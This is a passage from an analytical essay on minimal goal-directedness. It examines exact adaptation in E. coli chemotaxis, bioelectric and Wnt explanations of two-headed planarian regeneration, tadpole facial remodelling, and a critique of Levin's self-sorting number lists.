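A bacterium in a uniform solution holds its activity steady and wanders with no preferred direction. When it swims toward higher concentrations of attractant, its methylation lags behind the rising concentration, so its activity stays below the set point. This uncorrected error lengthens its runs. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that the feedback guarantees a return to the resting level only when the surroundings stay constant, and a swimming cell keeps changing its own surroundings.

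Mutant bacteria without CheR and CheB tumble at close to the normal rate but climb gradients very poorly. Strains that tumble at an unusual rate but adapt normally climb about as well as ordinary cells. So the value of the set point matters little for climbing, as long as the cell returns to it. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests viewing the exact return as a consequence of how the cell senses change over time. On that view, the steady activity is still a goal in the minimal sense, but it is a by-product of detecting gradients.

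Climbing a gradient is also a goal in the minimal sense, at least where the attractant has a peak, because cells gather around the peak and tend to return if they drift away. But climbing has no set point. The circuit responds to whether the concentration is rising or falling, and no particular concentration would make it stop. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) treats a goal-directed system as a small entity that moves inside a larger field and is directed by that field, with sunflowers as the standard example. This account suits bacteria, since the field would be the gradient, and a bacterium without a gradient wanders at random.

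Neither capacity is the same as surviving. *E. coli* climbs gradients of MeAsp, which it can't use as food. It is also attracted to the amino acids serine and cysteine, although both slow its growth at concentrations above about 0.1 millimolar. Cells also adapt less well to both amino acids over this range, which makes it harder for them to gather there. Neumann and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have favoured this poorer adaptation because it keeps cells away from harmful concentrations. The only evidence so far is that the two ranges match.

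### Bacteria as agents

The philosopher Fermín Fulda argued in 2017 that a bacterium is a simple agent that responds to what its surroundings offer, somewhere between an automaton and a thinker. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda says a defender of such a view must locate agency among physical causes and show that explanations still need to mention goals. Fulda accepts that calling something an agent would add nothing if physical causes explained everything it does.

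Fulda's main evidence is how an organism would have behaved in other circumstances. If a gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left, and if the food had been on the other side of a bacterium, its runs in that direction would have grown longer. In Fulda's view, the goal explains this whole pattern, while the mechanism explains only how each movement came about.

For *E. coli*, though, the circuit also explains the pattern. Anyone who knows the receptors and enzymes can work out what the cell will do if the food is on the other side. Where the two explanations disagree, the circuit gives better predictions. If the goal is to get food, a bacterium should ignore MeAsp, but the circuit predicts that the cell will swim towards it. Fulda could redescribe the goal as reaching attractants, which would correctly predict the response to MeAsp but not how long adaptation takes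 or the dose at which it fails.

A description of what the cell achieves is more useful across species than a description of its parts. Other bacteria, including *Bacillus subtilis*, also adapt exactly. A list of *E. coli*'s proteins gives no reason to expect this, but Yi and colleagues' argument links exact adaptation to integral feedback whatever the proteins are. This counts against the claim that a description of parts is always the best one. It gives less support to Fulda's view that goals set standards by which an action can be appropriate or inappropriate, because a set point in control theory requires only a value and a tendency to return to it.

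Fulda also distinguishes the goals of machines, which come from their designers, from those of organisms, which are their own. The difference is real, because a bacterium makes the enzymes that fix its set point, while a thermostat doesn't make its own dial. However, the Barkai-Leibler equation takes the enzymes as given, so it explains how a cell keeps its activity at the set point but not how the cell maintains and reproduces itself.

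### What the circuit leaves to evolution

For this one capacity, the evidence for the sufficiency claim is about as strong as evidence gets. CheR adds methyl groups at a constant speed and CheB removes them from active receptors. Together they keep activity at A*, though neither has that goal and no engineer assembled them. The model also made predictions that Alon's experiment could have contradicted. Its equation is not itself a law of how molecules collide, but *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2025) outlines how to derive a version of it from ordinary reaction kinetics, given suitable assumptions about the speeds of certain reactions. A shortage of methylation sites probably causes the failures at high doses.

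The derivation doesn't explain why CheB acts only on active receptors, why its maximum rate is higher than CheR's, or why the receptors bind aspartate. The standard explanation is natural selection, and the mutants that climb gradients poorly show that sensory adaptation is useful to bacteria now.

They don't show what selection favoured in the past. Alon's team thought the exact return might have evolved for its own sake or as a side effect of something else, such as the way the circuit amplifies weak signals. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* adds that a nearly exact return might be good enough for a living cell. Biologists could look for an answer by letting strains that adapt more and less exactly compete for many generations. If Neumann and colleagues' simulations are right, the more exact strains should gain little where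 gradients soon disappear, and more where a peak lasts long enough for cells to gather at it.

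## Regenerating flatworms and scrambled tadpoles

*E. coli* maintains a set point that no molecule represents, but Levin's laboratory argues that some animal tissues store a record of the body they should build in the pattern of voltages across their cells. If so, an experimenter could change the record and get the tissue to build a different body without changing its genes. The laboratory uses the term "target morphology" for the anatomy at which regrowth stops. Most of the evidence comes from planarians, small freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment, and the rest comes from tadpoles with misplaced facial organs.

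### Three days in octanol

Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, and the inside is normally negative. A cell is depolarised if its inside is less negative than usual, and hyperpolarised if it is more negative. Neighbouring cells share electric charge through gap junctions, channels that lead from one cell directly into the next. Octanol, a kind of alcohol, blocks these channels.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off planarians (*Dugesia japonica*). They kept the middle pieces in spring water with 127 micromolar octanol for three days, then moved them to plain water and counted heads on day 21. Of just under 600 pieces, 72 per cent had grown the usual head and tail, and 25 per cent had grown a head at each end. The rest had no eyes and no clear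 shape.

Oviedo and colleagues had reported in 2010 that worms with two heads keep regrowing both. Durant's team cut both heads off 100 such worms in plain water, and all 100 grew two heads again. Further cuts over several months gave the same result, until the worms were too small to cut. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, so it can't have been acting throughout those months.

An independent preprint, *Two-headed planaria*, also reports making two-headed worms with gap-junction blockers. Worms can grow two heads without any drug. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, a critique of another experiment from Levin's laboratory, mentions four two-headed worms from one untreated culture of a different species. Levin's group replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* that two-headed worms were extremely rare in its records of many thousands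 of *D. japonica* over 17 years. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a rate of 25 per cent.

### The worms that looked normal

Biologists usually assume that a treatment has not affected animals that look normal afterward. Durant's team tested this assumption by cutting the normal-looking worms again.

| Worms cut | Solution after the cut | Number | Grew two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | just under 600 | 25% |
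| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | 100% |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% |

Each time the team cut the worms that still looked normal and let them regrow in plain water, about the same share grew two heads. If the drug had not affected these worms, almost none of them should have grown two heads. If a quarter of them had already been committed to two heads and the rest were unaffected, the first cut would have revealed the committed worms, and later cuts would have produced hardly any more.

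Treated worms behave as if each has the same chance of becoming two-headed every time it is cut. If a quarter of the normal-looking worms become two-headed at each cut and none turn back, the share still looking normal after n cuts is 0.75ⁿ, which is 42 per cent after three cuts and 10 per cent after eight.

The two-headed worms have a goal in the minimal sense, because they return to the same form after each cut. The target of a normal-looking treated worm is less clear, since identical cuts lead to different bodies. Durant and colleagues suggest that these worms have lost a memory. In their model, a signal that travels from head to tail normally keeps the rear wound from becoming a head. A depolarised tail blocks this signal, so head and tail compete at the wound and the outcome is random. If this is right, octanol made the old target unreliable in these worms rather than replacing it with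 a new one.

### The evidence for an electrical record

The team looked for other differences between normal-looking treated worms and untreated ones. Markers for brain and head tissue, an early head gene called *ndk*, a tail gene called *frizzled-T* and the distribution of dividing stem cells all looked the same. But the team examined only about five to thirteen worms for most of these markers and didn't test several of the molecules that matter most to the rival explanation.

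A voltage-sensitive dye did reveal a difference between untreated worms and the treated worms that later grew two heads. In untreated worms, the head end is depolarised compared with the tail. The treated worms had a depolarised region at the tail as well. The dye reaches only about 50 micrometres into the body, so the deeper tissue may differ. The published comparison is with untreated worms, so we can't tell from it whether voltage predicts which treated worms will grow a second head.

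The team then tried to reverse the change with SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and hyperpolarises the tissue. Of 102 two-headed worms that received the drug after a cut, 34 per cent grew back with one head, and they stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms in the control group stayed two-headed. Among normal-looking treated worms, the drug reduced the share that grew two heads from about a quarter to 1 per cent.

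This is the best evidence for the electrical interpretation, because the team predicted the result from the voltage pattern. But the drug may not have worked by restoring a stored pattern. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016), the drug can also stop ordinary worms from growing any head. It may have only suppressed one head long enough for a tail to form there instead.

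The octanol result is similarly ambiguous. Gap junctions pass small molecules as well as electric charge, so blocking them doesn't show which of the two matters.

### A gradient and a switch

The rival explanation starts with Wnt, the signalling pathway that helps place the front end of a sea urchin embryo. In planarians, Wnt activity is highest at the tip of the tail and falls towards the head. Wnt works through a protein called β-catenin-1. *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* (2025) recounts that worms lacking this protein grow heads in place of tails, and that heads sprout around their edges even when they are uninjured. Some flatworm species can't regrow a head. *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms* (2023) found that inhibiting Wnt rescued all the head-regeneration defects it examined.

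In the common laboratory species *Schmidtea mediterranea*, any wound switches on a Wnt gene. *Planarian microtubules form a network within muscle and regulate injury-induced genes* (2025) reports that *notum*, a gene for a Wnt blocker, switches on mainly at wounds that face forwards. Wnt therefore stays low at the front, where a head forms. *Antagonistic Self-Organizing Patterning Systems Control Maintenance and Regeneration of the Anteroposterior Axis* (Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Wnt gradient maintains itself through feedback, and that the head and tail systems suppress each other.

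Mutual suppression can act as a memory. In a simple hypothetical model, H is the activity of the head programme at a wound and T is the activity of the tail programme:

dH/dt = 3/(1 + T²) − H

dT/dt = 3/(1 + H²) − T

Each programme fades by itself and slows the production of the other. The system has two stable states. In one, H is 2.62 and T is 0.38, so the wound makes a head. In the other, the values are reversed and it makes a tail. A third state, with both at about 1.21, is unstable, so a slight lead for either programme grows until the system settles in the stable state where that programme is higher. A drug that briefly pushes T below H can therefore turn a tail into a head, and the head remains after the drug has gone. No gene has to change, and nothing in the system represents the whole worm.

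This helps with a puzzle in *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* (2015). If someone cuts the head off a normal worm and both heads off a two-headed worm, the remaining pieces seem identical. Yet the first grows one head and the second grows two, so something must store the difference.

But the two pieces differ. A two-headed worm also has two pharynxes, or feeding tubes, one for each half of its body. If its signals follow its anatomy, Wnt is low at both ends of the piece, and the switch at each wound will produce a head again. The record could then be the state of the remaining tissue.

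Lasting changes to the body axis also occur without electrical treatment. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* (2025) describes another kind of flatworm that sometimes grows a second head at its rear. Researchers cut five of these animals and kept the middle pieces, each with a head facing backwards. Three kept that head as their only one, so their old rear became their new front. When these three reproduced by dividing, the new heads faced the same way as the reversed head. The other two began to resorb the misplaced head.

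The normal-looking octanol worms are harder for this account to explain. The switch at the rear of such a worm has already settled on a tail, which has normal *frizzled-T* activity, so the model gives no reason why the next cut should be more likely to go wrong than a cut to an untreated worm. Something else must have stayed abnormal, either the voltage or a part of the signalling system that Durant's team didn't measure.

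### Flattening the gradient before the cut

A 2025 experiment shows that a signalling gradient can leave this kind of hidden change. In 1898, T. H. Morgan noticed that very short pieces of planarian often grew two heads. He suggested that some material varies along the body, and that the ends of a short piece differ too little for one to become the front and the other the back.

Cleland, Vu and colleagues tested this idea in two species in *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity reveals tissue polarity contributions* (2025). None of the 394 pieces of *S. mediterranea* grew two heads. Pieces of *Girardia sinensis*, which probably belongs to the same genus as Morgan's worms, often did. Its 1 mm pieces grew two heads in 40 per cent of cases when they came from 18 mm worms, in 25 per cent when they came from 12 mm worms, and never when they came from 6 mm worms.

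The Wnt gradient stretches to fit the body, which would explain this pattern. A 1 mm piece covers a sixth of the gradient in the smallest worms but only an eighteenth in the largest, so the two ends of a piece from the largest worms are more alike. Pieces 2 mm long from those worms cover a ninth, and they mostly grew normally.

The team then flattened the gradient in intact *G. sinensis* with C59, a drug that stops cells from releasing Wnt. The worms spent seven days in the drug and then four days in clean water before the team cut them. More than 15 per cent of the 2 mm pieces from large worms grew two heads, including more than half of those from the middle of the body. Nearly all the control pieces grew normally. A little of the drug remained in the large worms, but applying that amount only after the cut had a weaker effect.

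So changing Wnt before an injury can change what the worm grows afterward, much as octanol does. The parallel is incomplete because the gradient was already recovering during the four days in clean water, while Durant's worms kept their altered response through repeated cuts. Cleland and colleagues add that the drug changed the gradient only modestly and other mechanisms could make short pieces fail. In *S. mediterranea*, the same approach produced double heads in two of 187 pieces. In the journal's assessment, the study was important but overinterpreted some results.

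### Which experiments separate the two readings

The two readings overlap because a voltage pattern is also a gradient. If it stretches with the body, it too predicts that short pieces of long worms will fail most often. Durant's team describes the voltage pattern as a switch between stable states and thinks voltage acts on the genes that build a head. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* (2020) describes Wnt's role in setting up the axis as well established, but leaves open whether an electrical difference or the transport of signalling molecules starts the process.

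Some experiments support an early role for voltage. *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration of Planarian Anterior/Posterior Polarity* (2019) found that depolarising a fragment during the first three hours after a cut changed gene activity by the sixth hour and led to two heads. In another test, Durant's team waited until two days after the cut, when a tail gene was active at the rear of all ten worms examined. Three days in octanol then made the gene's activity disappear in three of ten worms and weakened it in three more.

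Durant's team cites an earlier result that is harder to fit into a simple chain from voltage to Wnt to anatomy. The drug SCH-28080 suppressed extra heads even in worms that had lost much of their β-catenin-1. If voltage worked only by changing Wnt activity, the drug should have had little effect in those worms. But it would also suppress extra heads if it blocked head formation at a later stage.

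Work outside Levin's laboratory also provides evidence for an electrical influence. In *Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms*, Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues (2019) exposed middle pieces of *D. japonica* to an electric field for one hour. When the field opposed the worm's internal voltage gradient, the regenerating pieces took eight days to all have eyes, compared with six in the controls, and some eyes appeared in the wrong places. Only 60 per cent of these pieces survived, compared with 93 per cent of the controls, so general damage may account for some of the delay. A delay in regenerating a head is also much weaker evidence than a lasting change of body plan.

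Nerves may also signal which end of the body a wound is on. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019) proposed that this signal comes from the direction of the nerve cords, and used L-shaped cuts to test the idea.

The best test would use the normal-looking octanol worms. A biologist could measure voltage and β-catenin-1 along their bodies before cutting them, then correct only one of the two. If a flattened Wnt gradient stores the change, β-catenin-1 should be abnormal before the cut, and restoring it should make the worms regrow reliably even if the tail stays depolarised. If voltage stores the change, β-catenin-1 could be normal in the intact worm, and only correcting the voltage should help. *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* still describes the core mechanism of the choice between head and tail as unresolved.

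### New heads that tolerate barium

Levin's laboratory has also studied planarians in barium chloride. Barium blocks the potassium channels that cells use to maintain their voltage, and the worms' heads fall apart. *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, 2019) reports that worms kept in the solution grew new heads, which tolerated it.

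In the minimal sense, having a head is a goal of these worms, and they reach it by growing a head that works differently. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (2026) gives some idea of the harm they suffer in the process. The team put 50 worms in separate dishes of 1 millimolar barium chloride. Most lost their heads and some died. The researchers analysed gene activity only in fully regenerated worms, so their data leave out any that died or did not fully regenerate.

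The experiment doesn't show that the worm stores its target electrically. If anything, it counts slightly against that idea, because barium, a poison that disturbs voltage throughout the body, did not stop the worms from regrowing a head. But the differences in voltage between head and tail might survive even when every cell's voltage shifts. Measuring voltage along the bodies of worms in barium could test this.

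### How normal the tadpoles became

In the popular version of the tadpole experiment, a tadpole with a scrambled face still becomes a perfectly normal frog. *Bioelectric networks*, a 2023 review by Levin, says that the displaced organs take new paths "to achieve a normal frog craniofacial morphology".

The original result is more limited. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg and colleagues disabled a pump that moves hydrogen ions in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. This changed the cells' voltage, acidity and gene activity, and the tadpoles developed a wide range of facial defects. The team then tracked the shapes and positions of facial structures as the tadpoles grew, and some of the abnormal ones became normal. The team measured this correction before metamorphosis, the change from tadpole to frog, so it is evidence about the faces of older tadpoles, not adult frogs.

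Even partial correction shows that displaced structures don't all follow a fixed sequence of movements. An eye that starts half a millimetre too far back and makes only its usual movements should end up half a millimetre too far back, so the displaced structures that reached normal positions must have moved differently from those in ordinary tadpoles.

Each structure could respond to its distance from its neighbours, so the correction doesn't require a stored picture of a face. Some of it may also be part of normal growth, because untreated tadpoles become more alike in their facial cartilage as metamorphosis approaches.

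Correction also seems to depend on the cause of the defect. Tadpoles treated with the drug thioridazine remodelled their misshapen cartilage and abnormal eyes, but tadpoles treated with ivermectin showed no significant remodelling of the face. The comparison was small, with one or two batches of animals for some measurements. A tadpole with an intact record of its target and the means to act on it should correct both kinds of defect, so if the result holds up, ivermectin may have damaged the record or the means. Ivermectin opens chloride channels, which can change a cell's voltage, so an electrical record is one possibility among several.

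*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* reports that the remodelling doesn't depend on thyroid hormone, which drives metamorphosis, and that earlier research had left unclear how the animals detect a defect. Biologists therefore have good evidence that tadpoles correct errors, but don't know what sets the target. The original experiment caused the defects by changing voltage, but that is not evidence that voltage guides the repair.

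### Whether the target explains anything

The idea of a target led Durant's team to ask what a normal-looking flatworm would build next, and they therefore cut animals that most laboratories would have counted as unaffected. The result was a discovery, so by the standard that Levin accepts, this case counts against the explanation claim. It is not decisive, because Cleland's team found a similar hidden change by starting from Morgan's gradient.

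The worms may also store something simpler than "target morphology" suggests. The octanol experiments changed which ends grow a head, but the worms' existing genes and signals still built the head. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), from Levin's laboratory, reports that octanol made *Girardia dorotocephala* grow heads shaped like those of other flatworm species. The heads returned to their own species' shape after a couple of weeks, though, according to Popular Science's *Scientists Have Made Worms With Heads Resembling Other Species*. A record of which ends should grow a head would explain the two-headed worms. Nobody has yet shown that voltage also stores the head's shape.

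None of this counts against the sufficiency claim. If the electrical reading is right, the target consists of ions, pumps and channels, and a drug can change it. If the signalling reading is right, the target consists of proteins that suppress one another. Either way, parts without the goal of building a worm would together have that goal. The sufficiency claim would be in doubt if worms kept regrowing the same body after an experimenter had erased every physical difference between one end of a fragment and the other. Existing experiments suggest they would not, since weakening those differences made regrowth less reliable.

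## Number lists that sort themselves

When a flatworm or a tadpole does something surprising, a sceptic can say that biologists haven't found the mechanism yet. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin wanted a system that ruled out this reply, so in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024) they used sorting algorithms, the short programs that computer science students learn for putting a list of numbers in order.

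Each number stands for a cell or an organ, and the sorted list stands for a body with its parts in the right order from front to back. The team reported two abilities that nobody had written into the code. Lists temporarily became less sorted while getting around a damaged cell, and cells that followed the same rule clustered.

A sorting program normally moves the numbers from outside, with the whole list in view. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every cell its own rule and ran all the cells at once. They used three rules:

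- In bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own number is larger.
- In insertion sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller and all the numbers to its left are already in order.
- In selection sort, a cell has a target position, which starts at the far left. If the number there is larger than its own, the two cells swap, however far apart they are. If the number there is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

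Each rule sorts a shuffled list of 100 numbers. With bubble sort and insertion sort, the sorted list is a goal in the minimal sense, because the same rule will sort the list again if someone shuffles it. The paper describes the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", since no cell checks whether its swap has worked. But bubble sort does have feedback on the scale of two cells, because a cell whose swap fails will find the same pair out of order at its next comparison and try again.

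Selection sort is less dependable because, under the published rule, a cell's target never moves back to the left. Suppose someone swaps the first two numbers in the sorted list 1, 2, 3, giving 2, 1, 3. If the 1 acts first, it returns to its place. If the 2 acts first, the smaller 1 is in its target position, so its target moves to third place and it swaps with the 3. The 1 then swaps with the 3, and the list stays stuck at 1, 3, 2.

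### Lists with damaged cells

The team next froze some cells so that they never started a swap. Other cells can still swap with a movable frozen cell, but not with an immovable one. The table gives the number of errors left at the end of a run, averaged over 100 runs. An error is a number smaller than its left neighbour.

| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
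|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Conventional versions of the same programs, in which one controller moves the numbers, ended with more errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lists of independent cells tolerate damage better.

Some of these figures follow directly from the rules. Bubble-sort cells swap only with their neighbours, so they can't get past a frozen cell, and the numbers on each side of it sort separately. That usually leaves two errors, one on each side of the frozen cell. The left-hand error is missing only if the frozen number is larger than everything to its left, and the right-hand one only if it is smaller than everything to its right. For one frozen cell at a random place in a list of 100, this works out at 1.90 errors on average, and the study found 1.91. Selection-sort cells can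 move past the frozen cell, so usually only the frozen number is out of place, which causes one error.

The reported average of 2.64 errors for bubble sort with three movable frozen cells doesn't fit the published rules. Under those rules, two neighbours can stay out of order only if both are frozen, because otherwise the working cell would start the swap. Three frozen cells make at most two neighbouring pairs, so a finished list could contain at most two errors. Some runs may have stopped early, or the program may differ from its description, and either would make even this system a little less transparent than the team intended.

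### Whether the lists go backwards

The psychologist William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. When a card covers the poles of a magnet, the filings drawn to it press against the card forever, but Romeo soon finds a way around the wall that separates him from Juliet. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to move away from a goal in order to get closer later "delayed gratification", and they looked for it in their lists. They tracked "sortedness", the percentage of cells that follow the right order. Whenever it dropped and then recovered, they compared the size of the recovery with that of the drop.

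With bubble sort, the average score was 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. With insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. The team argues that a system moving at random would also go backwards sometimes, but should not do so more often when there are obstacles, so it takes the rising scores as evidence that the lists backtrack in response to damage. The trend also appeared in the conventional versions of bubble sort and insertion sort, so it doesn't depend on giving each cell its own rule.

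Four numbers are enough to show that the detour depends on what the observer counts. (The check that follows is not in the paper.) Bubble sort can take the list 2, 4, 1, 3 through these steps:

| List | Numbers smaller than their left neighbour | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column counts errors between neighbours, and by that measure the first swap makes the list worse. The last column counts every pair, adjacent or not, in which the larger number is to the left of the smaller one. This count falls at every step, so by this measure the list keeps improving.

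The same is true of any list in which cells swap only with out-of-order neighbours. Suppose a number *a* stands just to the left of a smaller number *b*, and the two swap. The pair *a* and *b* was out of order and no longer is. Every other number is on the same side of both of them before and after the swap, so its order relative to each stays the same. The count therefore falls by exactly one. Frozen cells can prevent swaps, but they don't add any other kind of swap, so the proof holds however many cells are frozen. (It does assume that one swap finishes before another begins with the same cells.)

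The study's data are consistent with this. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and shuffling puts half of them out of order on average, so bubble sort and insertion sort should both need about 2,475 swaps. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 for bubble sort, 2,483 for insertion sort, and 2,476 for a mixture of the two.

Selection sort needs a separate argument because its cells swap at a distance. In an unmixed list, a cell's target starts at or to the left of the cell and never passes it, so every swap moves a smaller number left and a larger one right. This puts the two numbers in order, and checking the numbers between them shows that the total number of out-of-order pairs can't increase. So selection sort, as the paper describes it, doesn't go backwards by this count either, though a single swap can lower the count by more than one.

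The paper defines sortedness only in words. The measure can't be based on the number of out-of-order pairs, because then sortedness would never have fallen during bubble sort. The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 therefore depends on the particular measure used. Frozen cells change the order of swaps, which may be enough to change how often measured sortedness falls.

Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that errors between neighbours are the right thing to count, since a tissue in their model stops moving once it has the right neighbours. They could also point out that a program that never let those errors increase would get stuck at 2, 4, 1, 3, where every swap of neighbours raises the count from one to two. Bubble sort gets past this point. Their paper similarly suggests that the lists may do well because no step in the code monitors progress.

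This helps explain why simple rules can succeed, but it doesn't make the cells like Romeo. Romeo cares how far he is from Juliet, and he moves farther away anyway. No cell responds to the total number of errors in the list, so no cell gives anything up when that total rises.

In Thoughtforms Life's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston advised the team to look for a quantity that sorting always lowers. His offhand example, the squared differences between neighbouring numbers, would not work because 4, 3, 2, 1 scores the same as 1, 2, 3, 4. The number of out-of-order pairs does work for each rule on its own. In that respect, the list resembles the marble in the bowl, which loses height until it can go no lower.

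### Cells that gather by rule

Because each cell has its own rule, the team could mix two rules in one list, much as embryologists combine cells from two species in one embryo. The mixed lists still sorted themselves. The team assigned the rules at random and tracked how often neighbouring cells had the same one. This share started at about 0.5, rose during sorting, and returned to about 0.5 by the end, because a cell's final place depends only on its number. For comparison, the team also ran lists in which cells had two different labels but all followed the same rule.

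| Rules in the list | Peak share of matching neighbours | Peak in the control | How far through the sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

In the discussion with Friston, Levin compares the clustering with a baseline of 0.5. The controls are a fairer baseline, since they also peak above 0.5, probably because a peak is the highest point of a fluctuating curve. The clustering exceeds the controls by 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12. These differences are modest but, over 100 runs, too large to be chance.

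Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is unequal speed. Selection sort needs only about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as the other two rules. Cells with the faster rule reach the right part of the list first, so they sit next to one another until the slower cells arrive and separate them. Similarly, if runners and walkers start a road race in one crowd, most runners are beside other runners ten minutes later, although none of them chose their neighbours.

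This explanation fits the finding that bubble sort and insertion sort, which need the same number of swaps, cluster least, but it doesn't explain why they cluster at all. The timing of their swaps may explain that, because an insertion-sort cell has to wait until everything to its left is in order, while a bubble-sort cell can start at once.

To see how far the clustering would go if sorting didn't break it up, the team used lists with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. No rule swaps equal numbers, so a run of ten fives can stay divided into two groups. In both mixtures that included selection sort, the clusters lasted to the end. In Thoughtforms Life's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, Levin says cells in these lists "cluster even more". Peak clustering was 0.69, 0.63 and 0.71, in the same order as in the table, so it rose only in the mixture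 of selection and insertion sort, by just 0.02, and fell slightly in the other two.

### Three goals for one curve

Levin and his colleagues have proposed at least three goals that the clustering might serve. In their paper, they suggest that the behaviour can "aim for" a particular value, such as 0.69. Levin told Solms, a neuropsychologist, that the cells look as if they are reducing uncertainty about their neighbours, because a neighbour with the same rule is more predictable. Adam Goldstein, a co-author, suggested to Friston that the list as a whole is becoming easier to describe, because someone could write "five bubble cells, then three selection cells" instead of naming the rule in every cell.

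All three fit the rising part of the curve, which isn't surprising, since people thought of them after seeing it. They predict less well. If 0.69 were a goal, a finished list should return to it after someone rearranges the cells within each run of equal numbers. It would not do so under the published rules, because equal numbers never swap.

To reduce uncertainty about its neighbours, a cell would need something in it that depends on how predictable they are. The rules use only numbers and positions. Levin acknowledges that the code contains nothing about predictions, but he thinks this is what makes the behaviour interesting.

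The second half of the curve is a problem for Goldstein's proposal, because the arrangement of rules becomes hard to describe again. The complete list does get easier to describe as it sorts, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the order of the numbers. Specifying one random order of 100 numbers takes about 525 bits, or yes-or-no answers, and specifying the sorted order takes almost none. Clustering at 0.72 shortens the description by only about 15 bits, and that reduction disappears before the sorting finishes.

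Friston was cautious about such readings. He told the team that a description of this kind acquires a teleology "in conversation, but only in conversation", and that nobody has to add one. But he thought it could be useful for comparing systems in different fields.

### The case for looking anyway

Zhang and colleagues argue that people assume they understand a system once they understand its parts, especially if they built it, and so never test what else it does. Computer scientists had studied these sorting algorithms for decades, but the team knows of no one who had looked for detours around damaged cells. The researchers add that underestimating a system also has downsides, such as missed medical treatments, and that scientists should try to get their estimates of agency "correct, not just low".

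Treating the list like a mixed embryo led to a finding, because it gave the team a reason to measure where the cells with each rule were. By the standard Levin accepts, that counts in favour of the approach. But the best explanation so far is based on how fast the rules work and doesn't involve a goal of clustering. The paper also says there is "no magic" and that everything in the lists follows from the rules, so Levin's later proposal about non-physical patterns has nothing to explain here.

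Brett Hall devoted an episode of his podcast, ToKCast, to the study. The episode, *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (Hall, 2026), has the words "Bait and Switch" in its subtitle. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a listener, vladiim, summarises the objection that once each number follows its own rule, the researcher is studying many interacting agents rather than the familiar algorithm. The listener adds that people have known since the Game of Life that simple local rules produce unexpected patterns.

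The charge of a switch seems unfair to the paper, which states the change and gives reasons for it. The charge is fairer to how Levin sometimes describes the work. He tells Solms that "something as dumb as a six-line sorting algorithm" has unexpected tendencies, but the clustering belongs to mixed lists of independent cells, which no textbook algorithm produces. But vladiim is too quick to add that agents with different strategies will "of course" separate. It took an experiment to find out that bubble sort and insertion sort barely did.

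The objection is right about the more general point that any set of interacting rules has countless side effects, some of which will look purposeful. For example, if someone painted every number above 50 red and the rest blue, about half of the neighbouring pairs in a shuffled list would match in colour, compared with 98 of the 99 pairs in the sorted list. If someone then shuffled the sorted list, bubble sort would separate the colours again.

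Separated colours therefore pass the test for a goal in the minimal sense, although no rule mentions colour. Disturbing a system and watching it recover shows that it returns to some state, but many descriptions can fit that state equally well. To choose between them, an observer has to create a case where they no longer fit the same state. If someone repaints the numbers at random, the list will still return to numerical order, but the colours will stay mixed. This shows that the list restores numerical order, and that the colours separated before only because they were linked to the numbers.

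### What to decide before looking

Levin told Solms that clustering "was just something we thought of to do", and that the lists probably have other tendencies that nobody has tested for. That is a reasonable way to find hypotheses. Someone who searches like this will always find something that rises, though, and can then call it a goal. To test whether it is one, an observer needs to settle several things before the next experiment:

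- which state or quantity is supposed to be the goal
- how to measure the distance from it, and why that measure is better than others that reach zero at the same point
- which disturbances the system should overcome
- what would happen if the system had no such goal

Alon's experiment on *E. coli* came close to this. The model had already specified which quantity should recover and which changes in protein levels it should withstand, and a rival model predicted that the recovery would fail.

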